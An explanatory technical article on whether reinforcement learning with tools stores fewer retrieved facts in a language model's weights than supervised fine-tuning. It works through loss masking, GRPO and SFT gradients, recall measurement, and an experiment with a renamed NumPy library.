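# Does reinforcement learning with tools store fewer facts in a model's weights than supervised imitation?

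## How tool-using episodes become training data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Anything it can recall without help is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Those numbers stay fixed once training ends, so developers often connect the model to a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a program that returns text on request. The model writes a query, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing with the result as part of its input.

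Developers train models to use tools on whole tool-using episodes, in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates expert trajectories, which are episodes recorded from a stronger model or a person. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the "policy") produces its own episodes, called rollouts. A scoring rule grades them, and each update makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Both methods aim to teach the model how to use the tool, but the training text also contains many facts that the tool supplied, many of which the model could not have recalled beforehand. Some of these facts may end up in the weights, and the two methods may differ in how many.

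### One episode, token by token

Take an invented company, Quillmere Optics, which exists in no training corpus. Someone asks for its founding year, and the model looks it up.

| Part of the episode | Text | Written by | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the founding year of Quillmere Optics? | user | 0 on every token |
| Search call | Quillmere Optics founding year | model | 1 on every token |
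| Tool output | Quillmere Optics, lens maker. Founding year: 1987. Head office: Leith. | tool | 0 on every token |
| Reasoning | The register gives 1987 as the founding year of Quillmere Optics. | model | 1 on every token |
| Answer | 1987 | model | 1 on every token |

The last column is the loss mask, which labels each token 0 or 1. The loss is the number that training reduces, and tokens labeled 0 add nothing to it. In an expert trajectory, "written by the model" means written by the expert whose episode the model imitates, but the labels are the same.

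The token "1987" occurs three times here. Its loss mask is 0 in the tool output but 1 in the reasoning and the answer, because the model wrote those lines, even though it copied the year from the tool. A fact that the model repeats from a tool output is a restated fact, and this route into the training loss is the restatement channel. "Leith" appears in the same tool output, but the model never repeats it, so it never enters the loss. Masking the tool output therefore does not settle whether training stores the founding year, since the copied tokens still contribute to the gradient.

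*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for teaching models to search by reinforcement learning, includes a similar episode from a real model. The model is asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The search engine returns a passage about Britney Spears that names McComb, Mississippi. The model then writes the place name four times, in two lines of reasoning that link it to Spears, in another search query, and in the answer. Once a first search has succeeded, later queries also tend to restate what it found.

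Some developers deliberately train the model on evidence it copies from retrieved documents. *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) masks the documents themselves but has the model write out, before its answer, all the potentially relevant evidence it has seen. The prompt asks for text that "preserves the original wording without modification". The researchers keep this evidence in the loss because the model generated it, so near-verbatim passages from the search engine enter the loss too. They also reward the evidence separately, based on how well a second, frozen model from a different family can answer the question from it alone. They want to make the model better at selecting and using what it retrieves, and they do not present the method as a way of storing facts.

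### Why developers mask the tool's text

For reinforcement learning, the mask follows from the arithmetic. The log-probability of an episode $y$ given a question $x$ splits into two sums, one over the tokens the model wrote and one over the tokens the tool returned:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t:\, m_t = 1} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; + \sum_{t:\, m_t = 0} \log P_{\text{tool}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

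Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the episode, $m_t$ is the mask, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token. The second sum describes what the search engine or database returns and does not contain $\theta$. Changing the weights cannot change what the tool returns for a given query, so this sum contributes no gradient. Without the mask, training treats the returned passage as text the model chose to write. The passage then becomes more probable after a good score and less probable after a bad one, though neither change reflects the model's decisions.

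That argument does not apply to SFT. Training on the tool's text would be ordinary language modelling on documents, which is how models learn most of their facts. Developers mask the text in SFT, usually because they want the model to learn only its own reasoning and actions. *POINTS-Seeker* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a search agent that handles images as well as text, gives this reason.

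A second reason for masking tool output is to keep the model from memorising it. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard database query language. The model can run trial queries, profile a column and search the stored values, and all three tools return raw database content. They write that training on this content would reward the model for memorising the contents of particular databases, and would also corrupt the gradient with tokens the model didn't choose. With the mask, they say, the model learns when and how to inspect a database "rather than to reproduce its contents".

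The mask does not fully support that last claim. One purpose of their value-search tool is to find the exact stored spelling of a name so that the final query matches a real entry. When the search works, the model writes that spelling in its SQL. The loss includes anything the model copies this way, even though the mask excludes the returned rows.

The experiments on masking mostly bear on the first reason. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic result in *Tool-Star*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to combine web search with a code interpreter. Their reward rule gives −1 to an episode with a broken format, 0 to a well-formed wrong answer, and positive reward to a correct one, with a bonus of 0.1 for using both kinds of tool. When they removed the mask, the reward fell quickly to −1 and stayed there, which means the model had stopped producing well-formed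 episodes. They note that earlier work with a single tool had found no such collapse, and they suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

Other groups found less damage from training without the mask. Jin and colleagues compared training with and without it using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of the algorithm described below. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model gave exactly correct answers 43.1 per cent of the time with the mask and 34.3 per cent without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.3 and 26.2 per cent. They describe the advantage as consistent, but the smaller model did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven datasets. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which uses a simulated search engine instead of a real one during training, reports an even smaller gap, with 36.07 per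 cent with the mask and 34.53 per cent without.

So masking helps, though how much varies widely with the setup. These ablations measured only performance with the tool switched on or reward during training, so they don't show whether the unmasked models memorised more of the returned text. They plausibly did, because training a model to predict a passage is a good way to get it to memorise the passage.

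### The two objectives

SFT minimises the following loss, which Liu and colleagues write in essentially this form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i} m_{i,t}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

$N$ is the number of expert trajectories in a batch, $L_i$ is the length of trajectory $i$ in tokens, $x_i$ is its question, $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$, and $m_{i,t}$ is the mask. The logarithm grows as the model gives the expert's token a higher probability, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the unmasked tokens. Liu and colleagues collected 5,439 such trajectories from Claude, Anthropic's model, running each tool call for real and keeping only the episodes that a judge model marked correct.

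GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that most of these groups use. It starts from a question $x$, samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current model, and gives rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model attempts the Quillmere question five times and gets it right twice. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. If all five attempts succeed, or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches nothing about that question.

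GRPO maximises this objective, in the masked form that Jin and colleagues use:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ \sum_{t:\, m_{i,t}=1} \frac{C_{i,t}}{G\,n_i} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big]$$

$$C_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

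$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled groups. $C_{i,t}$ is the contribution of one token, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in rollout $i$. Dividing by this number stops long rollouts from dominating. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the rollouts, so the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1 before the first update and moves away from 1 as the weights change. Every unmasked token in a rollout has the same advantage, whether it is a copied year or the word "the".

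The function $\text{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Jin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. For a token with a probability of 0.50 at sampling time, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.60 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.40 if it is negative. Clipping therefore limits how much the objective can gain from changing any one token's probability on a single batch of rollouts. Kakkar and colleagues use an upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2 so that rare successes can gain probability faster.

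The final term penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the original model. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and leave retrieved tokens out of this term too. Kakkar and colleagues start at 0.005 and reduce it to zero during training, while Dong and colleagues keep it at zero throughout.

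SFT always multiplies the term for the restated "1987" by 1, while GRPO multiplies it by the advantage, which can be positive, negative or zero. Clipping can also cancel the advantage's effect.

Many developers use both objectives on the same model. Kakkar et al. and Dong et al. run SFT first, then reinforcement learning. *Iris* (AllSpark Team, 2026) alternates between them. After each round of reinforcement learning, it selects successful rollouts on questions the model solves no more than half the time, and trains the model on them with SFT before the next round. The model can therefore be trained on the same text restating a fact, first with the GRPO objective and then with the SFT loss. Someone who tests only the finished model cannot tell which stage stored the fact.

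### Measuring what got in

Closed-book recall means answering correctly with the tool and its output removed. For a fact $f$ and a model with weights $\theta$, let $c_\theta(f)$ be the probability of a correct closed-book answer. Leakage is the change between the weights before training and the weights after it:

$$\text{leakage}(f) = c_{\theta_{\text{after}}}(f) - c_{\theta_{\text{before}}}(f)$$

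provided that training on tool-using episodes caused the change. In a pipeline with several stages, "before" has to mean the start of the stage in question.

The baseline matters even for an invented company, because a model asked for the founding year will sometimes guess 1987 by chance. If it answers 1987 in 1% of tries before training and 30% afterwards, leakage is 29 percentage points. The same test on the head office is a useful comparison. If recall of "Leith" also rose, and no rollout had repeated the word, the restatement channel could not explain that rise.

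The baseline is harder to get right for real facts. The AllSpark Team keeps a generated question for training only if a reference model fails it closed-book and then solves it when given the supporting evidence. This keeps the starting score low, but failing a question does not prove that a model lacks the underlying fact. In the perfume example, a comparison model that Jin and colleagues had trained without search answered Houston because it mistook Curious for a Beyoncé product. Its weights may already have stored Spears's birthplace. A test for leakage should use a direct question about her birthplace.

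Attributing a rise in closed-book score to the tool's text is even harder. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, a different starting point from the model in the perfume example, by reinforcement learning on the same questions as their searching models but without a search engine. Its average closed-book score was 0.271, against 0.181 for the instruction-tuned model answering directly before that training. On TriviaQA, which contributed no training questions, it scored 0.537 against 0.408. A closed-book score can therefore rise by this much without any leakage from a tool.

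Conversely, a flat tool-free score does not prove that the model stored no facts from training. Kakkar and colleagues tested their model without its tools and found 70.14 per cent accuracy after reinforcement learning, against 69.69 before. But they trained on 69 databases and tested on 11 others, so the test measured the model's general skill at SQL and could not show whether it had memorised rows from the 69.

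### Who wants the facts in, and who wants them out

An organisation that keeps private records in a database can decide who may query them and can delete a row, but neither control applies to a copy in a model's weights. Kakkar and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, say explicitly that they want the contents of databases to stay there. The same reasoning applies to hazardous information, such as how to make a toxin, which a developer might place behind a tool that checks the user's credentials. If training on successful lookups put that information into the weights, the model could recite it to someone who never passed the check.

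Facts that change quickly pose a milder risk. A model that had memorized last year's search results might stop searching for this year's and give stale answers. Liu and colleagues attribute false answers to questions about current events to reliance on fixed knowledge in the weights, and Jin and colleagues cite access to up-to-date information as one reason to train models to search.

Other developers would welcome some leakage, because lookups take time and money. *ZeroSearch* puts the cost of about 64,000 Google queries, over roughly twelve hours of training, at $586.70, or just under a cent each. It avoids that cost by simulating the search engine, not by storing the answers in the model. But a developer whose product gets the same questions with stable answers millions of times would want a training method that lets the model look up each answer only during training.

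## How strongly each method trains a fact copied from the context

Both methods include the restated "1987" from the Quillmere episode in the loss. How much that token changes the weights under each method depends mostly on the probability the model had already assigned to it.

### The push on one token

Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

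$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Let $y$ be the token in the training text and $p$ its probability. Then $\log p = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_v} = -p_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

Training to raise $\log p$ pushes the training token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$, and pushes each other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. The factor $1-p$ is close to 1 when the model gave the training token almost no probability, and close to 0 when the model was already almost certain to produce it.

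*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026), which asks why reinforcement learning is less stable than SFT, derives this expression for SFT. For PPO it derives the same expression multiplied by the advantage and the probability ratio $\rho$, with a gradient of zero once clipping applies. GRPO uses the same clipped term, and $\rho$ is 1 at the first update on a batch, so

$$\text{push}_{\text{SFT}} = 1 - p, \qquad \text{push}_{\text{RL}} = \hat{A}\,(1 - p)$$

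apart from the constants that come from averaging over tokens and the small KL penalty. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) likewise treat SFT as a policy gradient with a constant weight of 1.

The table shows this calculation for "1987" in three situations. The probabilities are illustrative, and the advantages come from the earlier group of five attempts, two of which succeeded.

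| Situation | $p$ | SFT push | RL push, correct rollout (+1.22) | RL push, wrong rollout (−0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output visible, the model copies the year in its own words | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.024 | −0.016 |
| Tool output visible, the year comes in a phrase the model would not have used | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | −0.57 |
| Tool output absent | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1.22 | −0.82 |

Within a row, SFT and a correct rollout train a copied fact about equally strongly. If reinforcement learning trains copied facts more weakly overall, the main reason must be that it encounters the rows at different rates than SFT does.

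Reinforcement learning can train on a token only after the model writes it, and a token with probability 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand samples. Averaged over samples, sampling a token with probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ times the advantage to the update. The value of $p(1-p)$ is about 0.02 in the first row, 0.21 in the second and 0.001 in the third. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, updates unlikely tokens much more weakly than likely ones. SFT doesn't have this limit because the token is already in the training text.

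*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) shows in an appendix that if a model trained on its own unfiltered samples with every weight set to 1, the average push would be zero. In the first row, 98 per cent of samples contain "1987" and push its logit up by 0.02, while the other 2 per cent contain something else and push it down by 0.98, so the two effects cancel. Any net training of the fact by reinforcement learning must therefore come from the advantages, which depend on whether the rollouts that state the year score better than those that don't.

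Clipping hardly matters for a copied fact in a correct rollout. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the cap on a token that starts at 0.98 would be 1.176, which no probability can reach. In the third row the cap is 0.0012, so a lucky guess stops being reinforced after a very small gain and must be sampled again in a later batch to gain more. SFT can keep raising the same token's probability on every pass through the data, though the gradient shrinks as $p$ grows.

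### Likely tokens in rollouts, unlikely ones in expert text

A model's rollouts consist of tokens it was likely to write. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model; if every token had probability 1/2, the perplexity would be 2. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) measured it with Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's own solutions had a mean perplexity of 1.16 on programming problems and 1.34 on mathematics problems, compared with 4.83 for reference solutions. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.86, 0.75 and 0.21. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) found the same ordering in models that also take images. Reasoning from GRPO rollouts had lower perplexity under the base model than reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

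*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots each token's probability, instead of an average, against the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options. Tokens in rollouts had either high probability or high entropy. The SFT data also had a sizeable cluster with low probability and low entropy, where the model was confident of some other word. The paper's example is a model that expects "ball" and has to learn "truncated icosahedron".

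A small amount of such text can account for a disproportionate share of the loss. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a student model trained on worked solutions with a tutor's hints inserted. The hints made up 3.5 to 4.6 per cent of the training tokens but a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss, because the student gave them a sixth of the probability it gave the surrounding text. After training, the student still gave the tutor's wording much lower probability than the hints it wrote itself, and the paper concludes that it had not memorised the wording. So a high initial loss on a text doesn't guarantee that training stores it in the weights.

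The "truncated icosahedron" example also shows that $1-p$ can overstate the pressure to learn a fact. Suppose the expert writes "Quillmere Optics, a 1987 foundation", where the student would usually have continued "a lens maker". After "a", the student writes a year only 31 per cent of the time, but when it does, it copies the right one 98 per cent of the time. That gives $p = 0.31 \times 0.98$, or about 0.3, and a push of 0.7. Training can raise $p$ from 0.3 to 0.98 just by teaching the student to expect a year in such a phrase, without storing anything about the company, so the 0.7 is best read as an upper limit. If the expert instead writes "The founding year is 1987", SFT also belongs in the first row, with a push near 0.02.

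Facts that no tool returned enter the weights more directly. An expert model that knows when a film came out may mention the year in its reasoning without looking it up. The student then can't copy the year from the context, and if it didn't already know it, it gets the push shown in the third row. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 33,000 search trajectories from proprietary models and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter search agent. They filtered out trajectories with tool errors, bad formatting, wrong final answers or low overall quality. None of these filters specifically checks that a tool returned each fact in the reasoning, so a trajectory with a correct answer could easily contain a fact from the expert's memory.

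It is unclear how often this happens. It would not strictly be a restated fact, and it wouldn't count as leakage of a tool-supplied fact, but it would produce the same rise in closed-book scores after SFT. Rollouts can also include facts from memory, but only facts the model already gives some probability, so they add less new information.

Tool use can make rollouts less predictable. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems over several turns with a code interpreter. The interpreter's output was often unlike anything in the model's earlier training, and although it was masked, the model's own writing afterwards became more erratic. In one plotted rollout, token probabilities were high in the first turn, the second and third turns had low-probability stretches, and the fourth was nonsense. A long tool-using rollout can therefore produce pushes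 as large as any in expert text. But these come from the model's writing becoming incoherent rather than from copying a clear result, and many would fall in failed rollouts with negative advantages.

Updating unlikely tokens also affects the likely ones around them. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved, under mild assumptions about the network, that the size of a single token's gradient in GRPO lies between two multiples of $1-p$ at every layer, where $p$ is the token's probability. They measured the effect while training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Tokens with probabilities above 0.75 changed more when only tokens below 0.25 were updated than when the tokens above 0.75 were updated directly. In ordinary training, tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more probable slightly less than half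 the time.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance. Tokens with probability below 0.2 gave a gradient with 409 per cent of the full gradient's norm, and tokens above 0.8 gave one with 50 per cent. (A subset can exceed 100 per cent because the full gradient also includes many tokens with small or opposing gradients.) A year copied with probability 0.98 is in the second group, whose probabilities are changed largely by the gradients of other tokens. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient before changing the weights, so the copied year's share of the batch's gradient matters more than the absolute size of its own gradient, and in reinforcement learning that share is small.

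### What SFT stores when nothing supplies the fact

The third row of the table is ordinary closed-book training, in which the model sees a question and an answer but no document. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent measurement of how well SFT stores facts this way. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, short questions built from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what language a work is in. They asked each question 20 times with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and kept other known facts aside for testing.

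The model eventually learned 94.6 per cent of the unknown facts. In the first one or two passes through the data it mainly learned the question-and-answer format, and its score on the unknown facts climbed only after that. As it climbed, accuracy on the held-out known facts fell, ending at 78.0 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent after training on known facts only. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a somewhat smaller drop.

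They also trained the small model on invented places, each with a real country as its answer. It learned the country for every place, whether there were a thousand places or a million. SFT can therefore store many new facts when the context doesn't supply them, at least if the test repeats the training questions.

A harder test gives a much lower figure. Shi and colleagues trained three models of about 4 billion parameters once through 9,600 question-answer pairs from technical documents and recent biomedical articles, then asked about 512 of the facts in new wording. Closed-book accuracy rose by an average of 15.2 percentage points. A typical SFT run on expert trajectories is closer to this setup, since the model may see a given fact in only a few sentences.

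Shi and colleagues also tested DFT, a method from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) that multiplies the SFT loss on each token by the probability the model already gives it. This changes the push from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$, the same factor that on-policy sampling produces on average. For an unknown fact that the model gives a probability of 0.001, the push becomes about a thousand times smaller. Models trained with DFT gained only 2.9 points on the same questions.

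The more likely explanation for the difference is that most of the new knowledge came in through tokens to which the model had assigned a low probability. General damage is a less likely explanation, because plain SFT lowered the models' scores on five general benchmarks almost as much as DFT did (by 28.1 points on average, compared with 30.6) and still taught five times as much. DFT imitates only one feature of reinforcement learning, since it has no rewards or rollouts.

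A penalty on drift seems to hinder the learning of new facts much less. Kaplan and colleagues added a term that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier snapshot, much as GRPO's KL term keeps them close to the original model's. The loss of held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, yet the model learned the unknown facts to within 1.5 points of plain SFT. The comparison is loose because they computed their penalty on the question-answer data, while GRPO computes its penalty on rollouts. Still, a KL term alone is not much reason to expect fewer stored facts.

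### Copying the year and storing it

None of those questions came with a document. In a tool-using episode, the search result is in front of the model when it writes "1987", and two different probabilities are in play:

$$p_{\text{copy}} = \pi_\theta(\text{1987} \mid \text{question, tool output}), \qquad p_{\text{recall}} = \pi_\theta(\text{1987} \mid \text{question})$$

Training on an episode that has the fact in its context directly raises the probability that the model states the fact when it can read it there. Leakage is a rise in the probability that the model states the fact closed-book, without that context. The loss on the episode can affect the closed-book answer only through weights the model uses in both cases.

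The model can raise $p_{\text{copy}}$ by getting better at copying. For instance, it might learn that the number after the label "Founding year" in a search result belongs in the answer. That skill works for every company in the register but doesn't raise $p_{\text{recall}}$. The model can also raise $p_{\text{copy}}$ by strengthening a stored link between Quillmere Optics and 1987, which raises $p_{\text{recall}}$ too. When copying already brings $p_{\text{copy}}$ to 0.98, a stored link can raise it very little, so the gradient does little to build one.

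An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues makes the separation plausible by showing that a model can learn a task from text full of new facts while storing almost none of them. A language model's attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, which copying requires, while its feed-forward layers process each position on its own and hold much of its factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it learned the task, answering 94.6 per cent of the known questions, but learned only 1.0 per cent of the unknown facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94.1 per cent of the unknown facts.

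The division is less clear in larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block still allowed enough fact learning to cause forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one part of it. Reinforcement learning also normally updates all the weights, so learning to copy can change weights outside the attention layers.

A change in $p_{\text{copy}}$ should carry over to $p_{\text{recall}}$ more when the network represents the two situations more similarly. Kaplan and colleagues model fact storage as a memory in which learning one fact disturbs another in proportion to the overlap between the network's representations of their subjects. Their experiment with invented places supports this. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena", some had random identifiers, and two other kinds were in between. With 10,000 new facts, held-out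 accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points for the intermediate kinds, and 10.3 points for the name-like places. The drop was larger for the kinds that measured as more similar to real cities.

The same reasoning extends to one question asked with and without a tool output. If $\kappa$ is the overlap between the two situations and $\eta$ the learning rate, then to a first approximation

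$$\Delta z_{\text{recall}} \approx \eta\, w\, (1 - p_{\text{copy}})\, \kappa, \qquad w = 1 \text{ for SFT}, \quad w = \hat{A} \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $\Delta z_{\text{recall}}$ is the change in the logit of "1987" when the model answers closed-book. This formula is an inference from the gradients: Kaplan and colleagues compared different subjects, and did not test the same subject with and without a document. If $\kappa$ is equal for both methods, an expert's unusual phrase contributes 0.7 where a correct rollout contributes 0.024, nearly thirty times as much per occurrence. The real ratio is probably smaller, because part of the 0.7 teaches phrasing and because experts often copy facts in plain words too.

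The overlap is hard to guess. A question about Quillmere Optics mentions the company with or without a search result, which suggests some similarity, but a page of retrieved text may change the model's internal state a good deal by the time it writes the year. An experimenter can avoid the problem by deleting the document from the training input and keeping the answer that relied on it. The model then has nothing to copy, so the push rises from 0.02 towards 0.999, and the training prompt becomes nearly the same as the closed-book question.

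## A controlled test with an invented software library

In *SE-BENCH*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment with both SFT and reinforcement learning, and repeated each with the document left in the training input.

### The library

NumPy is the standard Python library for numerical computing, and language models learn it well from their training data. Yuan and colleagues gave 268 of its functions nonsense names in a new package called zwc. For example, `numpy.mean`, which computes an average, became `zwc.kocito`. Each new function does the same job by calling the original, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the documentation to fit the new names. A model that has learned NumPy therefore mainly has to learn which name goes with which operation, plus some rules about the package's own array type.

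A model might have avoided the new names in two ways. NumPy arrays have built-in methods, so a program could get an average by writing `data.mean()` instead of calling `zwc.kocito`. The researchers blocked this by wrapping all data in a new array type that lacks those methods. A program could also have converted the data back to NumPy, so the researchers gave credit only to programs that passed every test case, computed their results with zwc functions and never imported NumPy.

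Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that three other strong models could all solve with ordinary NumPy. Each of the 718 training tasks needs one function. The test has 259 new single-function tasks and 440 harder ones that combine at least three functions.

Before any training, Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, attempted each test task 64 times. It solved 97.4 per cent of the single-function tasks at least once with ordinary NumPy, and 85.3 per cent with zwc and its documentation. With zwc and no documentation, it solved none. The baseline for leakage is therefore zero. Because the tasks themselves are easy, a model that fails them after training has probably not learned the library.

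### Four ways to train

The documentation in the prompt stands in for the output of a search engine, which this test doesn't use, and a function name that the model copies from the documentation counts as the restated fact. In all four basic conditions, the model writes its solutions with the documentation in the prompt. "Open" training keeps the documentation there while the weights change, and "closed" training removes it. The researchers also tried closed SFT followed by ordinary reinforcement learning without the documentation.

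The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved without documentation, averaged over five attempts.

| Training | Documentation during the weight update | 8B model, one function | 8B model, several functions | 4B model, one function | 1.7B model, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open SFT | kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open RL | kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed SFT | removed | 39.6 | 11.6 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
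| Closed RL | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed SFT, then RL | removed | 54.4 | 17.9 | 43.1 | 21.9 |

Open and closed SFT trained on the same solutions, so deleting the documentation accounts for the whole difference between 0 and 39.6. The $1-p$ argument predicts this difference, since the model can't copy `kocito` from the prompt without the documentation.

Another possible explanation is that open SFT failed because the test prompt lacked documentation and so looked unlike anything in its training. Yuan and colleagues checked this by giving both models the documentation at test time, as in open SFT's training. Closed SFT still scored higher, at 50.3 per cent against 46.3. Open SFT had not simply broken the model, which still solved nearly half the tasks when it could read the names. The check doesn't rule out that open SFT stored faint traces of the names that the model could use only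 with a familiar kind of prompt.

### From SFT to reinforcement learning, one change at a time

Closed RL trained on solutions collected the same way as those for closed SFT, but it scored zero. To find out why, the researchers built a form of reinforcement learning that is effectively SFT. It raises the log-probability of every correct solution with a weight of 1, ignores incorrect ones, and uses a high learning rate and a very large batch. They then restored the usual components of GRPO one at a time.

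| Version of closed RL (8B model) | One function | Several functions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT-like | 51.0 | 9.4 |
| with a learning rate ten times lower | 31.7 | 1.4 |
| with a batch of 64 solutions instead of 10,560 | 31.7 | 0.2 |
| with PPO's clipped objective | 0 | 0 |
| with GRPO's positive and negative advantages | 0 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that two features of standard reinforcement learning prevent it from storing new facts. To learn a new name, a model must greatly raise the probability of a string that had almost none, and clipping blocks large changes. GRPO also gives below-average solutions a negative advantage, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates erase new associations before the model has firmly learned them. They leave the exact mechanism to future work.

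### Does clipping explain the failure?

What clipping does here depends on which two probabilities go into the ratio. The model wrote its solutions with the documentation in the prompt but trains on them without it, so closed RL is not strictly on-policy. The standard correction for such a mismatch would multiply each solution's update by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{no doc}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x_{\text{doc}})}$$

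where $y$ is the solution and $x$ the prompt. For a solution containing `kocito` the numerator is practically zero, which would wipe out the update. The researchers left this correction out for that reason. The ratio that clipping acts on presumably compares the current model with the model at the start of the batch, both without documentation, so it starts at 1.

That ratio made the clipping in the ablation unusually severe. The researchers split each batch of 10,560 solutions into mini-batches of 64 and updated the weights after each one, for 165 updates per batch. A given function name appears in roughly 39 solutions per batch. Each appearance can raise the name's probability further without clipping, but clipping stops the increase at a cap until the next batch begins.

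verl's *Config Explanation*, the settings guide for the training framework they used, gives 0.2 as the default clipping range. Under that setting, a token that starts at a probability of 0.001 reaches 0.0012 in one batch and needs 35 batches, or nearly 5,800 updates, to pass 0.5. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues plot closed SFT runs lasting about 1,200 updates. A clipped run of that length would get through about seven batches and bring the token only to about 0.0036. Clipping isn't an absolute barrier, since updates to other tokens can carry a probability past the limit, but a score of zero is unsurprising here.

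The same reasoning may not apply to the closed RL run in the main experiment. That run used 32 questions per batch, with eight solutions for each. If the weights changed only once per batch, the ratio was exactly 1 at every update and clipping never took effect. Yuan and colleagues do not give the mini-batch size for this run, so clipping may not have contributed to its zero result. Repeating the SFT-like run with clipping but only one update per batch would help settle this, because clipping would then leave the gradient unchanged.

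### Do negative advantages explain it?

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Suppose eight solutions to one task all call `zwc.kocito`, and four pass while four fail for other reasons, such as a misused array. The passing solutions have an advantage of +1 and the failing ones −1, so the updates that raise and lower the probability of the name cancel, apart from small effects of length and wording. The SFT-like version would train on the name in the four passing solutions and ignore the failures. When the documentation is shown, most solutions may well contain the name, so GRPO would have few solutions without it for comparison.

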